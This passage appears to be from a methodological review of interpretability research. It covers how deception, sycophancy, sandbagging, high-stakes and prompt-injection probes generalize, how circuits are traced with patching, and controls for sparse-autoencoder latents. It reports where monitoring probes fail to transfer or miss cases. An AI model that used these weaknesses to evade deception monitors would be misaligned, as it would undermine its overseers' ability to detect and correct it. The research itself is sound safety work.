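
Some matrices look much better. In *Rift*, a study of a small Qwen model, *Rift* (2026)

 reports an AUROC of 1.0 in every off-diagonal cell. There, a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history perfectly. The test was tiny, with 12 facts per subject, and only the subject changed. The format of the questions and the way of obtaining lies stayed the same.

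*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) shows that a probe's score on other data can depend heavily on what makes an example count as deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with pairs in which the same unfinished fact follows an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The best score was 0.992 on a test set where the answers within a pair were also identical and only the preceding text made one of them deceptive. On a role-play set where the answers themselves differed, the best score was 0.706.

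*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on five kinds of true and false statements, such as empirical, logical and ethical ones, carried over well to one another's data. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

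One explanation is that the model represents each kind of truth along a separate direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues for this on the grounds that most pairs of probes have a cosine below 0.5. But as with the image probes for "rock", different weights can still produce similar scores. Ying and colleagues compare probes A and B with a measure that takes the test data into account:

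similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √( (w_A · Σw_A) × (w_B · Σw_B) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. The measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B was trained on that kind of data and classifies it almost perfectly, a probe that agrees with B will also do well. The measure can help explain why a probe failed to transfer, but it can't predict a failure on unlabelled data.

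### Language proficiency

The problem also occurs outside deception. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict an essay writer's proficiency in the language, from beginner (A1) to near-native (C2). They used 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine corpora, and activations from seven embedding models.

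They tested the probes in two ways. In the first, they held out a random fifth of the essays. In the second, they trained on eight of the nine corpora and tested on the ninth, repeating this for each corpus. The scores below measure agreement with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and large errors lower the score more than small ones. The baseline uses only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

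| Predictor | Random essays held out | Whole corpus held out |
|---|---|---|
| Probes (average) | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Three measures of length | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Advantage of the probes | 0.141 | 0.043 |

The study reports that the probes fell by 37.9 per cent, though these averages imply about 35 per cent. The last row is more informative, as it shows that the probes lost about 70 per cent of their advantage over simply measuring length when applied to a new corpus.

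A probe can make a good guess at an essay's level by recognising the language or the exam topic. In the Italian corpus, 96 per cent of the essays are at levels A2 or B1, while in one of the English corpora 76 per cent are at B2 or above. The corpora also differ in how people rated the essays. Five of the nine are the only corpus in their language, so leaving one of them out changes the language as well as the collection. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

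### Why the high-stakes probes did better

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that did carry over to other data. The probes were meant to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. McKenzie and colleagues trained them for Llama 3.3 70B entirely on examples written by GPT-4o, and report a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six other datasets. Five of the six contain natural text, including medical dialogues and chatbot conversations.

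The most important difference is probably the concept being probed. A reader can usually tell from the text whether a conversation is high-stakes, whoever wrote it, so the probe doesn't have to detect an intention. Language models that saw only the text did about as well as the probe or better.

The training data were also unusually varied. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for examples, it relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent situations first and then write several messages for each, varying in tone, length, language and style. They also removed examples that a simple word-count classifier could identify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". The probe still relied on some individual words, and it flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery because the message contained the word "emergency".

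The test may also have been easier than deployment. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could succeed by learning what GPT-4o tends to label as high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels. The researchers also dropped ambiguous cases from both sets, which a deployed monitor could not do.

Model size seems to matter less. Bajwa and Poesio reused the training data on Llama-3.1-8B, and their attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, scored 0.755 on the chatbot conversations. The original attention probe on the 70-billion-parameter model had scored about 0.96. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that scale explains the gap, but McKenzie and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 0.887, compared with 0.916 for the large one. Other differences between the two pipelines, such as the amount of training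 data and the choice of tokens, may explain more of the gap than model size does.

A probe with a good AUROC can still miss many cases. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones. McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose using such probes as a low-compute first filter and having a language model check uncertain cases.

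### More varied sources

If a probe learns the peculiarities of one dataset, training on several should help. Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probes. A single direction can therefore work for all of them, though finding it may have required examples from each dataset.

Leaving one dataset out of training is a better test of whether a probe carries over. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applies this test to probes for whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one question collection had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three others. Training on several collections and testing on one left out raised the AUROCs by 0.23 to 0.42 in three instruction-tuned models.

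Varying the style of the examples can also help. Kumar found that deception probes collapsed when the model answered like a pirate or a poet. Probes trained with four such styles scored an average of about 0.98 on four new styles. The held-out examples used new styles but the same kind of deception, so varying the style does not address the failures in the transfer matrix.

The number of sources matters less than whether they break the correlations a probe could use as shortcuts. The proficiency probes were trained on eight corpora, each with its own link between topic and level, and still failed on the ninth. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in the emails or web pages an AI agent reads. To remove two known shortcuts, they added two kinds of negative examples: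 the same conversations without the attack, and harmless notices in the attack's formatting.

The table shows the median results for six models in applications that the probes were not trained on. Both columns use the same classifier, so the differences between them come from the training data.

| Measure | Standard training data | With matched negatives |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on the conversation without the attack | 39% | 6% |
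| False alarms on harmless look-alikes | 81% | 10% |
| Attacks caught when written as plain text | 89% | 58% |
| AUROC, attack against the conversation without it | 0.91 | 0.92 |

In applications the probe had not seen, training with matched negatives removed most of the false alarms, but the probe also missed more attacks and its AUROC barely improved. In applications it had seen, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98. Part of what the probe learned from the better data was evidently still specific to those applications.

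### A few real examples

A researcher may have a handful of verified cases of misbehaviour and thousands of ordinary responses. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether it is better to use all the negative examples or to keep the classes balanced. They used two tasks, detecting spam emails written by people and detecting dishonest answers that Llama 3.3 70B had generated itself.

With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were only 0.000 and 0.007. A difference-of-means probe shows why one would expect this. If activations vary around their class average with variance σ² in some direction, the variance of the estimated difference in that direction is

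σ² × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With three of each, this is 0.67σ². Raising the negatives to 1,750 halves it to 0.33σ², but no number of negatives can reduce it further, because the remaining error comes from the three positives. With 100 of each, it is already just 0.02σ².

Extra negatives make the estimate more precise without making the positives more representative. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, using all the negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012 when there were few positives and lowered it by 0.011 when there were many. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of legitimate messages, the probes caught slightly less spam with all the negatives in both cases.

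They also had a language model write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the results worse, probably because the probes began to learn the language model's style.

Training on a few labelled examples from the data a probe will be used on can improve it. McKenzie and colleagues continued training their synthetic-data probes on labelled examples from the target datasets, and 32 were enough for a clear improvement. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 such examples.

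### Choosing among directions

The last remedy restricts the directions the probe can use. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-play and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They took the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations varied most, then trained the probe on only a small subset of them.

To find out whether a good subset of components existed, they built one step by step, each time adding whichever component most improved the score on the target dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. For comparison, they had a language model read the role-play examples at the two ends of each component, describe the contrast, and judge whether it would apply to other data. This method selected 19 components without using any target data.

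| Components available to the probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice achieved 78 per cent of the possible gain on insider trading but only 25 per cent on sandbagging. On a third dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. These results come from one model and one training dataset, so it is too early to say how dependable the method is.

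### Why the target data can't serve twice

Yoo and Skapars call the bottom row of that table an upper bound. It used labelled target examples, so it doesn't estimate how a role-play probe would do on unfamiliar data. Anyone with those labels could also train on them directly, which gave 0.936 and 0.869 with the same 100 components.

A probe chosen using the test data can also score well by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 20 useless candidate probes on 50 positive and 50 negative examples. If the probes' scores are unrelated to one another, the best of the 20 will have an AUROC of about 0.61 on average. On fresh examples, its AUROC would average 0.5. Yoo and Skapars avoided this problem by choosing components on four-fifths of the target examples and scoring the probe on the remaining fifth. But that fifth came from the same dataset, so the score is weak evidence of how well the probe would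 work on a dataset that wasn't used to choose the components.

The same applies to choosing a layer, a threshold, a mixture of training sources or the sign of the scores. Ying and colleagues chose their layer and type of probe using the five kinds of true and false statements, which left the sycophancy and deception datasets for testing. A researcher with a probe for legal language could make all these choices using contracts and statutes, and look at her court judgments only after the probe was final.

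## How prompt sets limit claims about circuits

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not which parts of the model use it. Circuit research tries to find those parts by intervening on the model. The result again depends on the chosen text, because every intervention compares one prompt with another.

### How researchers trace a circuit

Most studies use patching, the copying of activations from one run into another, in the same four steps:

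1. Write prompts that all pose one task, which the model usually gets right.
2. Give each prompt a counterpart that changes or removes the correct answer and leaves the rest alone.
3. Patch one component at a time from the counterpart into the original, and see how the output changes.
4. Average the effect over all pairs, and keep the components (or the connections between them) with the largest effects.

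For one component e and one pair of prompts, the effect is

S(e) = (output on the original with e's activation from the counterpart) − (normal output on the original)

If e has the same activation on both prompts, S(e) is zero, even if the model could not do the task without e. The choice of counterpart prompt therefore determines what S(e) measures, as in the earlier example of Paris and Rome.

### The indirect-object task

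The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small predicts who receives something. Cunningham and colleagues later used the same task in their sentences about Alice and Bob.

The prompts came from 15 sentence templates, which the researchers filled with 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects. Every name, place and object was a single token, so that positions would line up across prompts. The counterparts used the same templates with three unrelated names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give this pair:

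- **Original:** "Then, Scott and Jeremy went to the hospital. Jeremy gave a snack to" (the answer is Scott)
- **Counterpart:** "Then, Michael and Anderson went to the hospital. Rachel gave a snack to" (no name is clearly right)

| Differs, so a swap can reveal it | Stays the same, so a swap can't |
|---|---|
| which names appear | that a name should come next |
| that one name occurs twice | the structure of the sentences |
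| where the repeated name first occurred | the hospital and the snack |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. Some of these heads detect that Jeremy's name has appeared before. Others use this information to direct attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

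To test the circuit, the researchers disabled the other heads by replacing their activations with averages over the three-name prompts. They then measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The whole model averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the circuit reached 87 per cent of that logit difference.

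An average keeps only what is constant across prompts, so the disabled heads still supplied the information that a name should come next. The 87 per cent measures how well the circuit chooses between two names when the rest of the model has already narrowed the answer to a name.

### New counterparts for a new question

The heads that steer attention away from Jeremy might pass on his name or his position in the sentence. The three-name counterparts change both, so they can't separate the two. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote more counterparts and copied only these heads' outputs from them. The table shows four cases for the hospital sentence.

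| Order of names in the counterpart | Name information | Position information | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott, Jeremy, Jeremy (unchanged) | correct | correct | 3.55 |
| two new names in the same pattern | unrelated | correct | 2.45 |
| Jeremy, Scott, Jeremy | correct | reversed | −0.99 |
| Scott, Jeremy, Scott | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

Position information clearly matters more than name information. The model still preferred the right name when the name information was useless, but it switched to the wrong one when only the position information was reversed. The researchers could establish this only with prompts in which the two kinds of information disagreed. Similarly, a probe can separate truth from a confounder only if the two disagree in some examples.

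### Prompts that break the explanation

If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Scott, the correct answer, a second time. The model rated the wrong name as more likely on 23 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.7 per cent of the original ones. When the extra sentence mentioned Jeremy instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

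Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on prompts like these.

| Times the right name appears | Whole model | Circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (original prompts) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

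The circuit outperformed the model on prompts that the circuit should not have been able to solve. This counts against it as an explanation, because a circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's behavior, including where the model has difficulty.

Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the test. In the original prompts only Jeremy's name repeats, so the circuit includes connections from the second "Jeremy" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Scott". The test disables everything outside the circuit, so the repetition heads receive no input from the second "Scott". The circuit therefore always suppresses Jeremy, which happens to be correct. In the whole model, the connections from the second "Scott" also work, and some of the heads divide their attention between the two repeated names.

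When the researchers traced new circuits on the altered prompts, they found the same 26 heads. They had to add 10 connections to the original 110 for the first variant and 20 for the second. This is good evidence that the heads do a similar job outside the original templates. However, the new circuits recovered only 77 to 78 per cent of the model's logit difference, and the variants are similar to the original prompts, with just a sentence or two added.

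### How the test changes the score

Miller and colleagues repeated the test of the original circuit with other reasonable settings. They replaced individual connections instead of whole components, used activations from single counterparts instead of averages, or made the replacements at every token instead of only at tokens outside the circuit. The published score was 87 per cent, but other combinations gave scores below zero or above 100.

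The order of averaging and dividing also affects how much of the model's performance a circuit appears to recover. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98 per cent. Dividing separately for each prompt gives 75 and 1,000 per cent, which average to 538 per cent.

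Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that these extremes mostly come from dividing by a small number and don't mean that the circuit has failed. This seems right for the outliers, but scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned as much as 50 percentage points. The average can therefore be good even when the circuit does noticeably better or worse than the model on many prompts.

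Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until the researcher also chooses how to disable the rest of the model. A tiny artificial model shows why. At each position, it reports what share of the characters so far are x's. Researchers compiled it from a short program, so they know exactly how it works. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Swapping activations between inputs never changes that information, so the connection drops out of the circuit, but setting the activations to zero destroys the information, so the connection stays in.

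Setting activations to zero might reveal what both prompts share, but Wang and colleagues avoided it because zero is an arbitrary value that later parts of the model may never normally receive, and because it gave noisy results in practice.

The direction of the swap matters too. Researchers can copy activations from the counterpart into the original run to see what breaks the answer, or copy them the other way to see what restores it. If two components must both work, breaking either one has an effect, but restoring only one does not. If either is enough alone, restoring one has an effect, but breaking only one does not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists this among the reasons a recovered circuit may not identify a unique mechanism. GPT-2 small has redundant heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three main heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5 per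 cent, because other heads took over.

### Drawing the prompts again

Different samples of prompts might produce different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year ("greater-than").

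One study varied the prompts by bootstrap resampling, generating new datasets, and rewording. Bootstrap resampling draws a new set from the existing prompts with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. To compare two circuits, the study divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 would score 0.56.

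| Model and task | Resampled | New dataset | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Reported average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

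The averages for resampling and new datasets also include three results for verb agreement, whose prompts the researchers did not reword. Over the five rows shown, the average is 0.43 for resampling and 0.75 for new datasets.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. This is odd because bootstrapping is meant to imitate drawing new data, so it should not produce far more variation than new data does. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, the circuit's answer differed from the model's on 66 per cent of prompts after bootstrapping, but on only 15 per cent with new datasets. The two sets of runs may have differed in more than how the researchers drew the prompts.

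The indirect-object circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct were also tiny, with 3 to 12 connections depending on the settings, and they disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. If two circuits of seven connections differ in just one, their overlap is only 0.75. The GPT-2 small result is more informative because those circuits disagreed with the model on only 11 per cent of prompts and still overlapped by just 0.67.

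Circuits vary between prompt sets partly because a connection's effect differs from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was about half its average. With the fast approximation that researchers use on larger models, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. If the two are equal, an average over 100 prompts is uncertain by about 10 per cent. Connections well above the cutoff for inclusion will then stay in the circuit, but those near it may be included with one set of prompts and left out with another. More prompts should help, and *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of vision models, found that circuits became steadily more stable as the number of images grew.

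Better estimates also help. Wu and colleagues changed how the approximation weights its measurements, and the resulting circuits were at least as stable across separate samples of 1,000 prompts as those from the usual method, and often more stable.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 0.8. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on verb agreement met this threshold, with an overlap of 1.00.

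An intervention built from a circuit can stay similar even when the circuit's connections change with the prompts. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits in Gemma-2-2B to build vectors that shift the model's behaviour. Between two draws of contrasting examples, the circuits overlapped by 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Each vector averages many feature directions, so the exact connections hardly matter for the intervention, though they would matter for explaining the behaviour through the circuit.

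### One task, several circuits

Averaging over prompts makes sense only if the model processes them the same way. Wu and colleagues tested this by tracing a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, so noise in single prompts can't fully explain why the circuits differ.

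This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after rewording. One possible reason is that a circuit averaged over a mixture of templates can stay stable as long as the mixture does, even if no single prompt uses it. The kind of rewording probably matters too. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined prompts that ask a model to rate or judge sentences. In one case, rewording the instruction gave circuits that overlapped by 75 per cent, while circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65 to 70 per cent.

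A high score doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two tasks: adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. The table shows how much of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's behaviour each circuit recovered, where 1 is all of it.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Objects in boxes |
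|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found using the mixture of prompts did well on both tasks, and 98 per cent of its connections were also in at least one of the two circuits found for each task separately. A researcher who didn't know the prompts were mixed couldn't have told from the score.

Rai and colleagues then compared variants of a single task, such as indirect-object sentences with two or three people. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. These counts need care because the box task supplied 101 of the pairs, and even a modest loss counted as a failure if it exceeded the estimated noise. But some losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task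 and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

One proposal is to group prompts by which connections matter for each prompt, then trace a circuit for each group. Under this proposal, the groups are hypotheses about different mechanisms and still need to be tested.

### Successor heads

In a small study from Anthropic's 2024 updates, both the prompts and the method limit what the researchers can claim. They looked for successor heads, which are attention heads that map an item in an ordered list to the next one, such as Wednesday to Thursday. They used an 18-layer model and lists of numbers, letters, days and months, keeping only single-token items.

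Reading the model's weights revealed a head that mapped about 80 per cent of the items to their successors. A statistical decomposition of all the heads identified the same top three heads, and disabling heads one at a time ranked those three first, third and fifth in importance. A faster method, which estimates each head's effect from gradients, gave the same top head, but its other results had little in common with those of the other three methods. A study that used only the fast method would have reported a rather different set of heads.

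All of this evidence comes from bare lists such as "1 2 3 4". The researchers did not test whether the heads also work in ordinary prose, for example where a story moves on to "the next day, Tuesday", though they say it would be interesting to know.

### The prompts that don't reach publication

Researchers also choose prompts for which the analysis worked. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic drew attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another while a model processes a single prompt. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

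The share of prompts that researchers can explain limits any claim about how common a mechanism is. Suppose a team tries 40 prompts, gets a satisfactory account of 10, and finds planning ahead in 8 of those. The 80 per cent rate applies only to the 10 explained prompts. Nobody knows what happened in the other 30, so the rate across all 40 could be anywhere from 20 to 95 per cent. The traceable prompts may also be the ones with the simplest computation. Lindsey and colleagues present their findings as claims about particular examples, which the evidence can support. If a paper shows only its successes and doesn't say how many prompts its researchers tried, readers can't work out even this range.

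Researchers also select at an earlier stage, usually leaving out tasks that the model does badly. Rai and colleagues did this on the reasonable grounds that a circuit should explain something the model does reliably. As a result, the literature covers models' successes much better than their mistakes.

### The case for narrow prompts

Narrow prompt sets make it possible to answer causal questions. If the researcher from the earlier sections copied activations between two real contracts, the contracts would differ in hundreds of ways and their tokens would not line up, so she could not tell which difference caused a change in the output. She could instead use the prompt "The Buyer owes the Seller £500. The money must go to the" and a version with the two parties swapped. These prompts differ only in who owes whom, so any effect of copying activations between them must be related to that difference.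 She would learn nothing from this pair about how the model recognises a contract, but she could write another pair to study that.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives similar reasons for using the indirect-object task. The answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and the names, places and templates vary in controlled ways.

Wang and colleagues compare narrow tasks to model organisms in biology, where work on one species can lead to discoveries about others. The comparison holds only if someone checks whether the findings extend beyond the original task. They did some of this themselves, for example by confirming that certain heads also attend to the previous token on sequences of random tokens. They also used the circuit to predict, correctly, that repeating both names would lead the model to make mistakes. They concede that someone could have thought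 of those prompts without the circuit. Still, a prediction about prompts outside the original templates is a much better test of a circuit than another high score on the prompts used to find it.

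## Controls that separate the model from the text and from chance

Suppose the researcher from the earlier sections has added contracts to her recipes and trained a new dictionary. One latent gets the description "legal obligations", and the description scores well. Before concluding that the model has learned a feature for legal obligations, she can test three other explanations. The text could have produced this latent even if the model had learned nothing, or the latent could depend on a few words, such as "shall", or on the random values from which training started.

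### Random labels

Researchers worked on this problem for probes before sparse autoencoders became popular. A probe with enough weights can fit labels that have nothing to do with what the model represents. For example, a linear probe on 1,024-dimensional activations can almost always fit 1,000 examples perfectly, even with random binary labels.

Held-out examples don't always reveal this, because the same words appear in the training and test texts. A probe could memorise that "indemnity" and "tenant" belong to legal text and then do well on new contracts. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in 2019. Their control tasks give each word in the vocabulary a random label and keep that label wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words. They then compared the two scores:

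selectivity = (accuracy on the real task) − (accuracy on the control task)

Suppose a probe with a hidden layer gets 96 per cent of the real labels right and 91 per cent of the random ones, while a linear probe gets 94 per cent and 62 per cent. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies, so it is 5 points for the first probe and 32 for the linear one. The linear probe is better evidence about the model despite its slightly lower accuracy, because it could not have scored so well just by memorising a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang found that many commonly used probes had low selectivity.

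Random labels are unrelated to anything else in the text, so this control measures only how much a probe can memorise. If every contract in the data has numbered clauses, a highly selective probe for legal text could still be detecting the numbers. The researcher needs a contrast set like those described earlier to check for this.

### Random weights

For dictionaries, the corresponding control replaces the trained model with an untrained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared five versions of the Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

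| Version | Weights | Vector that represents a token at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Initial | the starting values before training | random, but the same at every occurrence |
| Re-randomised | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | random, but the same at every occurrence |
| Re-randomised, token vectors kept | random, as above | learned |
| Noise input | learned | a new random vector at every occurrence |

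They trained dictionaries for each version on 100 million tokens of web text and had a language model describe 100 latents from each. To score a description, a language model read it alongside passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with noise input scored close to chance. The randomised versions scored relatively poorly for the smallest model, so the control can still separate trained from randomised versions in some cases. Heap and colleagues also tried training on a billion tokens instead of 100 million for two models, and got similar results.

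The noise input suggests why random networks score so well. If a word enters the network as the same vector each time, some trace of that vector survives the random layers, and a dictionary can find it. In the initial version of the largest model, for example, one latent was active on the word "trainers" whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. A description of such a latent can predict when it is active even if no learned computation produces that activity. Random layers may also make activations easier to split into sparse parts, as they did in some small simulations, but Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

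A high average score is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned. The trained model's latents could still be less trivial than the random model's, because two dictionaries can have the same average score even if one contains latents for single words and the other contains latents for ideas. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the two models' latents are equally trivial.

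To look for this difference, they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token i in its strongest examples. H is 0 if a latent is active on only one token, and 3 if its activity is split equally between eight tokens. H rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised ones. In the randomised models, latents with high H tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

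A wide spread isn't enough, since the latents for noise input had the widest spread and no consistent meaning. Our researcher should look at both measures. If the "legal obligations" latent is active on "shall", "undertakes" and "is bound to", and the description still predicts its activity, a random network is a much less likely source than if the latent were active only on "shall". She can also train a dictionary on a randomised copy of her model and check whether any latent there is active on the same passages.

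A researcher can also keep the trained model and leave the autoencoder untrained, as the 2026 study of bird photographs did. This control measures matches that arise by chance. Randomising the model instead measures how much the text and the network's design contribute without learning. A researcher needs both controls to claim that a latent's match is not due to chance and that the latent reflects what the model learned.

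### Inserting a few words

Even in a trained model, a latent may depend on much less than its description suggests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests this for latents that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such latents by comparing a model's step-by-step reasoning with other text. But the two also differ in vocabulary, with words like "wait" and "first" much more common in reasoning.

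Ma and colleagues began with this usual method. They took two reasoning collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, and compared each with ordinary text from the Pile. They used 1,000 passages of at most 64 tokens from each source and recorded each latent's highest activation in every passage. They then ranked the latents by

d = (average on reasoning − average on other text) / (standard deviation within the groups)

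and kept the top 100. The main experiments covered seven layers in three models, which makes 14 combinations of layer and reasoning collection.

For each of these latents, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most in the reasoning text. They inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary passages, using eight methods, and compared the latent's activations with those on ordinary passages without insertions. They kept the largest effect across the methods, measured on the same scale, d. The table shows how many of the selected latents responded in some combinations.

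| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Strongly (d at least 0.8) | Moderately (0.5 to 0.8) | Weakly (0.2 to 0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | mathematics | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | mathematics | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | general | 25% | 14% | 20% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | general | 26% | 17% | 24% | 33% |
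| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | general | 6% | 4% | 33% | 57% |

The main result is the share of latents that responded, which is the sum of the first three columns. It was between 45 and 90 per cent in the 14 main combinations and fell to 43 per cent in additional tests on Gemma 2. Taking the best of eight methods did not inflate these figures much, because with 500 passages per group, a latent would pass 0.2 on at least one method by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

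However, only 23 to 66 per cent of the latents responded strongly in the main combinations, and 8 per cent or fewer did so in Gemma 2. In the second row of the table, insertion raised the median activation from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 found on real reasoning text. The average rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 found on reasoning text, but a few very active latents dominate it.

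The test also can't show that a latent represents only the inserted words. A genuine latent for contract law would probably respond to "indemnity" in a recipe too. Applying the same procedure to latents that nobody had picked for reasoning would show whether the selected ones depend on single words more than other latents do.

A second measurement suggests that many of them do depend on a limited vocabulary. Ma and colleagues calculated how much of each latent's total activation over the reasoning text came from the 30 tokens with the highest average activation. In the main combinations, 30 to 52 per cent of the latents had more than half their activation on these tokens when the reasoning text came from the mathematics collection, and 63 to 78 per cent did when it came from the general one.

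That choice also changed which latents the method selected. For a given layer of a Gemma 3 model, the top-100 lists from the two collections shared only 11 to 32 latents. Two random lists of 100 drawn from 16,384 latents would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is not just chance. Still, researchers using different collections would have reported mostly different "reasoning features".

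### Why a dictionary may favour the words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect latents for typical words. They describe an activation during reasoning as

x = a·v + b·g

where v is the direction for a recurring word and g is the part that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. This second part spreads over many directions. If the dictionary has one latent for each direction, all at right angles, the penalty α reduces every coefficient by α/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

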